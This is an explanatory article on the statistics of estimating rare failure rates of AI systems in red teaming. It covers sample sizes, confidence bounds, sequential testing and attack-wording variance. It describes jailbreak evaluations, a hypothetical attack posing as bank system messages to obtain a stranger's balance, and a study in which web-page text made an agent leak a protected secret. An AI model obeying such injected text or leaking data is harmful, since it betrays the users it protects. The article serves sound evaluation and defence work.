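# Sample size and choice of attack variants when estimating rare failure rates of AI systems

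## What is a failure rate, and what is it a rate of?

A failure rate is the probability that an AI system does something it should not do in a single test drawn from a stated population of possible tests. Evaluators often estimate failure rates through red teaming, in which they attack a system on purpose and record how it responds. Red teaming can be used just to find examples of bad behaviour, and one example proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators increasingly also use it to produce numbers, which they then use to support large claims, such as that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked.

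Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and should refuse to give one customer's details to another. An evaluator wants to know how often attackers can get past that refusal. The goal of the attack is to obtain a stranger's account balance. The evaluator picks one attack class, a group of attacks that share a style or mechanism. Every attack in this class is written to look like a message from the bank's own computer system. Each specific text in the class is a wording, or variant. The class holds far more wordings than anyone could write down, but the evaluator writes only five.

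One run of one wording against the assistant is a trial. After each trial a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, grades the response as a failure or not. The evaluator runs 1,000 trials of each wording, 5,000 in all, and the judge marks 50 failures. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the judge grades as successful, is therefore 1%. (The attack's success is the assistant's failure, so both words refer to the same event.)

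### Why rare failures matter

Suppose one in every 10,000 requests to the bank's assistant is an attack of this class, 1% of those attacks succeed, and nothing else causes a leak. The assistant then leaks on one request in a million. If it handles a million requests a day, the bank should expect one leak a day.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the same figures. One failure a day is an average, so the number varies from day to day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%.

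A pre-release test of a thousand requests drawn from the same traffic would have a 0.1% chance of producing even one leak. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models receive billions a day. They give two reasons why a model can pass a test and still fail after release. The test requests may differ in kind from the real ones, or there may be too few of them. More realistic test requests help only with the first problem. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect behaviour that is almost impossible to observe in testing to appear with some regularity once the public uses a model.

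### A percentage needs a population

The bank now has two figures for one weakness, 1% and one in a million. They differ because each has its own target population, which is the distribution of attacks or requests to which the evaluator's claim is meant to apply. The 1% is the rate among attacks of one class, and the one in a million is the rate among all incoming requests. Without a stated target population, the 1% is only the result of 5,000 trials. Statisticians call the unknown quantity, here the rate in the target population, an estimand, and the number computed from the data an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat every attack success rate as an estimate and ask which estimand it estimates.

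To define the estimand, they borrow the idea of a threat model from computer security and give it three parts. The success criteria specify which responses count as failures. The bank would have to decide, for instance, whether the assistant fails when it merely confirms that a stranger has an account. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers want, such as balances, home addresses or card limits, and in what proportions. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can refine an attack by testing it on the assistant itself or has to prepare it on another system.

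The judge only approximates the success criteria, so it can misclassify responses. The criteria themselves can also be precise but have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure, a definition that any judge could apply perfectly.

A failure rate applies only to the set-up in which it was measured, so its description should include the set-up too. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded appropriately in 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own site, the figure was 94%.

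Evaluators must also choose how far the claim should reach. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this choice. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions, and it needs a wider margin of error because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bank faces the same choice with its five wordings, which it has little reason to care about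 except as examples of the rest of the class.

All of this is best settled before testing starts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, recommends defining in advance what a test measures, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. The guide does not cover red teaming, but the same advice applies to it.

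### Three quantities from one table

Even for a fixed population, "the failure rate" can mean several things. The table breaks down the bank's 50 failures by wording. For now, its probabilities are simply the observed shares, although 1,000 trials without a failure do not prove that a rate is zero.

| Wording | Failures in 1,000 trials | Failure rate per trial | Chance of at least one failure in 10 trials |
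|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| D | 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| E | 45 | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Mean of the five | 10 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The mean rate over wordings is 1.0%. This is the chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker picks one of the five wordings at random and tries once. The mean depends on how much weight each wording gets. The evaluator gave each wording an equal share of the trials, but real attackers copy from one another. If nine attacks in ten used wording E and the other four wordings shared the remainder equally, the mean rate would be 4.1%, even if the assistant stayed the same.

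The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is a different quantity. An attacker who picks a wording at random and sends it ten times has an 8.4% chance of getting the balance. Picking again before each attempt raises that to 9.6%, because the attacker no longer commits all ten attempts to a single wording that may never work. The chance can rise steeply with k. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% within 90 independent attempts. Angell and colleagues found the effect in a real model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, by sending it 313 harmful requests with no attack technique. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word, but 74.0% produced at least one when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

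Many published attack success rates are of this at-least-one kind, though the term doesn't make that clear. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly count a goal as reached if any attempt reached it, so the percentage is a share of goals, not of responses. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the same term for a rate that can fall sharply, rather than rise, as the number of repeat evaluations goes from one to ten, because its rule for counting a success gets stricter.

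The last rate is that of the worst wording, 4.5%, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who already knows what works. Wording E is only the worst of the five tested, and the class holds many more, so a longer list would probably have included a worse one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that such maxima generally grow with the number of options tried. Choosing the highest score also favours wordings that scored high by chance, so an evaluator should test the chosen wording again on fresh trials before quoting its rate.

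Which of these figures to report depends on which users are the concern. The mean rate is enough for curious customers who try something once. For a persistent thief, the relevant figure is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. For a thief who already knows an effective wording, it is the failure rate on the worst wording.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

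They find the same mistake in published work on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method, which samples responses under many generation settings, against 31% for an established method that searches for a disruptive string of text to add to the request. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

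Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output set high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in a large earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the result makes it unclear how much the elaborate attack added.

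Measurement validity, the other requirement, means that the procedure measures the estimand. The test requests can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from that same earlier comparison and checked them against the OpenAI policy that the requests were meant to violate. Compliance would have been a clear violation for one request, a borderline case for seven and no violation for two. A high success rate on such a list is poor evidence of danger. The choice of judge can also make a measurement invalid. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks translated into less common languages scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another.

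### What an ordinary confidence interval leaves out

Evaluators usually attach a confidence interval to a rate, a range built so that, over many repetitions of the test, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. That promise covers only the kinds of chance that the calculation includes. At least four things make the outcome of a trial vary:

- the goal, since an assistant may guard balances better than addresses
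- the wording
- the system's own output, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time
- the grading

Suppose the bank's evaluator had tested only wording C and seen one failure in 1,000 trials. The estimated failure rate would be 0.1%, with a confidence interval well below the 1% average of the five wordings. That interval would be correct for wording C but far too low for the class, and 100,000 more trials of the same text would only narrow it around wording C's rate.

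Messing (2026) writes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that published intervals at best reflect repeated sampling at identical settings. They omit the variation that comes from the choice of prompt and judge, which does not shrink as test items are added. In his safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors (the measure of uncertainty used to calculate an interval) were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

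Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.66 percentage points, on 300 election-related requests that broke the company's rules. That margin is about what the textbook formula gives for one failure in 300 independent draws. It accounts for chance in which requests the set contains and in how the model answered, but not for a different judge or for styles of attack missing from the set. The range also extends above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the same test, and the card gives no margin for that score, although 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate well above zero.

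## How many independent trials does it take to bound a rare failure?

Claude Opus 5 had no failures on 300 rule-breaking election requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. This figure assumes that the trials were independent, as do all the standard sample-size formulas. Each trial must be a fresh draw from the target population, with the same chance of failure, and no outcome can affect another. Trials that share a wording or a template usually break this assumption, so they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

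### From a clean run to an upper bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that n independent trials produce no failure is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 5% failure rate would almost never get through 300 trials cleanly, while a system with a 0.1% rate would do so 74% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

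For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The constant is 3 for 95% confidence and about 4.6 for 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, favours the exact formula because it works at any confidence level.

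*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. They also apply it to some side effects discovered only after the drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is, according to the review. When a test finds no failures, the bound depends only on the number of trials. Even a perfectly safe assistant tested 30 times gets an upper bound of 9.5%, so the bound should not be quoted as an estimate of the failure rate.

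When a test produces failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For rare failures, this bound is approximately 4.74/n after one failure in n trials and 6.30/n after two.

| Upper bound to reach | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
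| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. To show that the bank's assistant leaks on fewer than one request in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a leak, drawn from the bank's ordinary traffic.

The same calculation applies to each wording in the bank. Wordings A and B each produced no failures in 1,000 trials, so the upper bound on each one's failure rate is 0.30%. Wording C produced one failure, so its upper bound is 0.47%. A difference of one failure is not enough evidence to rank C as more dangerous than A.

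*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the figure of 2,995 trials for a different rare error, in which a detector flags human writing as AI-generated. It also explains that the 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that holds over many repetitions of the test, not the probability that the true rate lies below one particular bound. The bound also does not predict that the next batch of trials will be clean. The evaluator must fix the number of trials before seeing any outcomes and use test material that played no part in building the system. If the bank's developers had trained the assistant to refuse certain attacks, a clean run on those attacks would be weak evidence about the rest of the class.

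The bound applies only to the population the trials were drawn from. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tests a method for getting language models to write valid engineering models, reports no failures in 604 cases. It infers a failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of four AI back ends.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact method gives a lower bound of zero when no trial has produced a harmful response. If the true rate is small, getting a lower bound above zero can take a very large number of trials.

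### Four ways to calculate the bound

The exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent trials. The bounds in the table above are one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds.

The textbook normal interval replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. It takes the observed failure rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If no trial fails, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Taken literally, that would mean we could be certain the system never fails, even after three trials. With one or two failures, the lower end of the interval usually falls below zero, because a symmetrical bell curve is a poor fit for the skewed distribution of failure counts near zero.

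The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate. A candidate rate p stays in the interval if it differs from the observed rate p̂ by no more than a set multiple of √(p(1 − p)/n). Every candidate rate between 0 and 1 has a standard error above zero, so the interval does not shrink to a single point when no failures are observed.

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the data. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the uniform prior becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the upper bound is that distribution's 95th percentile. Unlike the other three methods, this one lets the evaluator say that the rate has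 a 95% probability of lying below the bound, given the prior.

| Method | 95% upper bound, no failures in 1,000 trials | 95% upper bound, one failure in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0.26% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.30% | 0.47% |

The normal method gives a smaller upper bound after one failure than the exact method gives after none. The Bayesian figures are close to the exact ones, but they depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which lowers the bound after 1,000 trials without a failure from 0.30% to 0.19%.

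In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, drawing success rates at random between 0% and 100%. The normal method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well even in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend both, but consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

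Few of those simulated rates were close to zero, so the experiment understates the problem for rare failures. Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, set the true rate at one in a million and simulated 100,000 tests of each size. In tests of five million trials, which produce five failures on average, the normal interval contained the true rate only 87% of the time. The Wilson interval did so 96% of the time and the exact interval 98%. In tests large enough to produce 100 failures on average, all three percentages were within half a point of 95%.

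The normal method's errors also tend to make a system look safer than it is. When a test should produce five failures on average, it produces two or fewer about 12.5% of the time, and the normal interval then lies entirely below the true rate. The interval lies entirely above the true rate only about 0.5% of the time.

Bai and Lam call it circular to trust the normal interval once a test has produced enough failures, say 30, because inferring from 30 observed failures that the expected number is about 30 already relies on a large-sample argument. They found the normal interval reliable when the evaluator decides beforehand to keep sampling until the 30th failure. If the system hardly ever fails, though, such a test could go on almost indefinitely.

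Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the confidence level must hold, and the Wilson interval otherwise. Bowyer and colleagues give more weight to keeping intervals narrow. For an upper bound on a dangerous failure, the exact method is the better choice because the extra width does little harm. A system with a true failure rate of 0.28% would have no failures in 1,000 trials about 6% of the time, and the Wilson bound of 0.27% would then be too low.

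### Bounding, estimating and comparing

If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, its failure rate is bounded below 1%. But even a system with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than that target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The test's power, meaning the probability that it correctly shows this system's rate to be below 1%, is therefore 74%. Planning 473 trials and allowing one failure raises the power to 92%. The evaluator has to choose the plan before testing starts.

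In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out exact tests and power curves for claims that a capability is absent, meaning that the system succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a stated threshold. They applied these to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

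Estimating a rate takes many more trials than bounding it. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing it by p gives the relative standard error, r, which for rare failures is about 1/√(np). Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 1/(p × r²)

Since np is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the test produces. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, regardless of how many trials it takes to collect them.

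Comparing two models means detecting a difference that is smaller than the larger of the two rates, with uncertainty on both sides. For rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per model is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. Distinguishing rates of 1% and 0.5% then takes about 3,679 trials per model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports the same figure. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, takes about 4,670 trials per model.

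| Rate p | Bound the rate below p, with no failures | Estimate p with 10% relative standard error | Tell p from half of p, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 9,900 | about 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 100,000 | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 1,000,000 | about 371,000 |

Kaur compared eight widely used test sets with this standard. None had 80% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, had 22.6% power, and the largest set, with 2,100 items, had 59.3%. A developer who had halved a 1% failure rate would therefore usually fail to show it with AdvBench. The eight sets measure different things (one mainly tests whether models refuse harmless requests), so these figures reflect their size, not their quality.

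### What a clean result is worth as evidence

An upper bound rules out high failure rates but doesn't directly measure how strongly the data favour a low one. To address this, Kaur asks how far a result with no failures should shift belief between two specific rates, p and half of p. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a clean run of n independent trials, the ratio is:

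[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n, or approximately e^(−np/2)

An evaluator might start out thinking two failure rates equally likely, then see no failures in 520 trials, the size of AdvBench. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%, because a clean run is likely at either rate (59% at the higher and 77% at the lower).

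The table gives Kaur's sample sizes, which follow directly from the formula.

| Factor by which a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Running 299 trials without a failure bounds the failure rate below 1%, but it reduces the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of only 4.5. A system with a 0.5% rate would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, so the result is somewhat surprising under either hypothesis.

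Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that a single result can shift belief under a given testing budget. With a fixed test set, no result favours the lower rate more strongly than a clean run, one with no failures, so the number of trials sets the ceiling. At a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean run cannot even halve the odds once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

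That conclusion depends on the budget. Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million answers in their study of Llama-3.1-8B, but those answers came from only 313 requests, so they were far from three million independent draws. Kaur's formula also covers adaptive campaigns, as long as each whole campaign counts as one trial.

A single failure can carry more or less weight than a clean run. Each failure is twice as likely at rate p as at half of p, so the likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is:

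2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1)

A clean run shifts the log odds by about np/2 towards the lower rate, and a run with one failure shifts them by about ln 2 − np/2 towards the higher rate. The shifts are equal when p = ln 2/n, or about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 trials. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean run when p is below this value, and weaker when p is above it.

At p = 0.1%, for example, one failure in 520 trials raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while zero failures lower them by a factor of 1.30. At p = 1%, one failure in 520 trials favours the lower rate by almost seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures in that many trials.

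These results depend heavily on the choice of p and half of p as the two hypotheses. Because the rates differ by a factor of two, one failure can at most double the odds in favor of p. If the rival hypothesis were a rate a thousand times lower, one failure could raise those odds almost a thousandfold. A reproducible failure nearly settles whether the system can fail in this way at all, but no number of clean trials can rule that out. Kaur treats this as a separate question and warns against comparing evidence between the two questions.

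Kaur derives the strength of evidence required from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing an assistant with the higher rate would cost L times as much as needlessly delaying one with the lower rate. Releasing it has the lower expected cost once the odds of the higher rate are no more than 1 to L. The likelihood ratio of the clean result therefore has to be at most:

1 / (L × starting odds)

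If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. Reaching it takes 915 clean trials when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The starting odds are the weak point, because evaluators seldom have firm grounds for them. An evaluator who started with odds of 1 to 10 on the higher rate would need 458 clean trials instead of 915 to make the same decision.

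### Stopping a test early

Fixed-size bounds hold only if the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance. Suppose the bank's evaluator plans 299 trials, hoping for a bound below 1%. If a failure occurs, the evaluator extends the test to 473 trials, where one failure still gives a bound below 1%. If a second occurs, the evaluator extends it again to 628. Any of these three sizes would be valid if fixed in advance, but extending the test this way gives a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% a 9.3% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

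Statisticians call this peeking. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they cross the significance threshold. The data alone may not show that it happened, so readers need to know the evaluator's stopping rule.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) considers a comparison of two identical treatments, tested at the 5% level each time researchers look at the data. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a similar rate, 37.6%, for a hundred looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the chance of a false alarm can reach 100% if the sample size has no limit.

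An evaluator who needs 299 clean trials can safely stop at the first failure and record that the system did not pass, because the run can no longer end in a pass. If the system fails 1% of the time, the test then takes about 95 trials on average.

Sequential tests let the evaluator check the results after every trial. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945 and manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between two rates and stops when the ratio crosses either of two limits. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the logarithms of these limits. The limits themselves are (1 − β)/α for a pass and β/(1 − α) for a fail, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system with the higher rate and β is the accepted chance of failing one with the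 lower rate.

Suppose a sequential test compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, with α at 5% and β at 20%. The system passes once the data are 16 times as likely under 0.5% as under 1%, and it fails once they are 4.75 times as likely under 1% as under 0.5%. Each failure doubles the likelihood of 1% relative to 0.5%, and offsetting it takes about 138 trials without a failure. A system that never fails passes after 551 trials.

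A fixed-size test with similar error rates takes about 1,940 trials and passes a system that fails at most 12 times. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the sequential test takes about 1,230 trials on average by Wald's approximation, roughly a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report similar savings, up to 40% fewer trials on average when the dangerous capability is absent.

The number of trials that sequential testing saves depends on the fixed-size test it replaces. It saves trials compared with a test that tolerates some failures, but it cannot shorten the clean run needed to pass a test that tolerates none. A system that fails 1% of the time has a more than 5% chance of completing any run shorter than 299 trials without a failure, so no rule can pass a system after fewer clean trials and still limit the chance of wrongly passing such a system to 5%.

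Wald's test can also run for a long time when the true rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be why the test never became common in clinical trials. An evaluator can set a maximum number of trials, but has to account for that limit when calculating the error rates.

Newer methods do not need a single stopping rule. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each step, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any step, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid.

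Many of these methods work like a series of bets against a hypothesis. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. *CELEUS* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to language models. The zero-failure test is another example. To test the hypothesis that a system fails at least 1% of the time, the evaluator stakes everything on the system never failing. The stake reaches 20 units after 299 clean trials, but a single failure before then loses all of it. An evaluator who bets more cautiously keeps some money after a failure but gains more slowly from clean trials.

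Anytime-valid tests are flexible, but they need more data to detect a real effect because they are stricter than they have to be. In the *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulation, they raised false alarms only about 2% of the time when 5% was allowed.

Some tools instead end a test once the estimate is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute's optstop, introduced in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), ends a test when a Bayesian interval becomes narrower than a chosen width. In nine settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, it cut between 57% and 97% of the trials and barely changed the scores.

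Those savings do not carry over to rare failures. The lowest success rate among the pass-or-fail settings was about 5%, and Pilditch set the target in all nine settings to an interval five percentage points wide. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop by default requires an interval five times narrower than the user's target. With Pilditch's target, that interval would be one point wide, still far too wide for a claim about a rate of 0.1%. The intervals optstop produces can also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch warns that rates close to 0% can cause the same problem. An evaluator who wants to certify a low failure rate would have to set a much narrower target and check the final result against an exact or anytime-valid bound.

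## How much does the measured rate change when an attack is reworded?

Rewording an attack without changing its aim can raise or lower the measured failure rate by a factor of thousands, and repeated trials of a single wording cannot reveal this.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of rewording on 309 of the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They asked Grok-3, a language model made by xAI, to write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make any of them a better attack. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four requests because they concerned biological hazards. They then estimated how likely each version was to produce a harmful answer, using a method that needs far fewer samples than direct counting. Paraphrasing a request could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their results for two randomly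 chosen requests.

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 670 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 710 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 in 7 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 4 |
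| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 |

The last column gives the most harmful of 25 rewrites, not a typical one. If the original were one of 26 interchangeable wordings, at least one rewrite would be more harmful than it 25 times in 26, or 96% of the time, even if rewording lowered the risk as often as it raised it. The table is therefore evidence that wordings of one request differ widely, but not that rewording usually makes a request more dangerous. The smallest figures are also the least certain. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is far too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 200 billion.

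Direct sampling confirmed the high rates. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimated rate. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the rewrites. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An ordinary test would miss many of these differences. In the Llama-3.1-8B example about gender, the worst rewrite is about 10,000 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful answer, but 100 trials of it would still have an 87% chance of producing none. An evaluator would therefore probably record 0 out of 100 for both wordings.

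### Five wordings of one attack

Large differences also appear when failures are common enough to count directly. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make an AI agent leak a fake secret they had given it to protect. They counted a trial as a successful attack only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the altered page but not after reading a clean version.

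Rahman and Kim selected the two most effective of eight wordings. Each of the two had made OpenAI's GPT-4o leak in all 20 trials, and they belong to separate attack classes because they used different mechanisms. Rahman and Kim then wrote five paraphrases of each and ran every paraphrase ten times. They published the range, mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each class, and only one set of five results fits the figures for each class.

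| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 20 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Five paraphrases, 10 trials each | 0%, 0%, 60%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 70% |
| Mean of the five | 52% | 14% |
| Published standard deviation | 45 points | 28 points |
| 95% interval from pooling 50 trials | 39% to 65% | 7% to 26% |
| 95% interval from five wordings | 52% ± 62 points | 14% ± 39 points |

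The last two rows use the same data for different questions. Pooling treats the first class as 26 leaks in 50 independent trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 39% to 65%. That would be reasonable if the evaluator had written a new text for every trial. But there were only five texts, so most trials repeated something the evaluator already knew. Once a wording has leaked nine times out of nine, a tenth leak provides very little information about how often the next wording will leak.

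To make a claim about the class, the evaluator should treat the five wordings as the sample and their five rates as the data. The usual interval for a mean is:

mean ± t × s/√m

Here m is the number of wordings and s is the standard deviation of their rates. The multiplier t is 2.78 for five wordings, higher than the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The published standard deviation of 45 points, which describes the spread among these five wordings, gives an interval of 52% ± 56 points. The standard estimate of the spread in the whole class divides the sum of squared deviations by four instead of five, which raises s to 50 points and widens the interval to ± 62 points. Both intervals cover every possible rate from 0% to 100%, so the five wordings barely narrow down the class average.

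This formula assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which poorly describes rates that cluster at 0% and 100%. A cruder calculation avoids this problem by counting the wordings that worked in more than half of their trials. Three of the five did, and the exact interval for the share of such wordings in the class runs from 15% to 95%. The interval rules out little except a class in which hardly any wordings work. Both calculations also assume that the five wordings are a random sample of the class, but Rahman and Kim wrote them by hand. For this reason, they call their pooled rates descriptive and say that the rates depend on the wordings they chose.

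The same calculation gives a much wider interval for the bank's assistant. Pooling its 50 failures in 5,000 trials gives an interval of 0.76% to 1.32%, while treating the five wordings as the sample gives 1.0% ± 2.4 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from wording E, which was by far the most effective, because five wordings are too few to show how common such effective wordings are.

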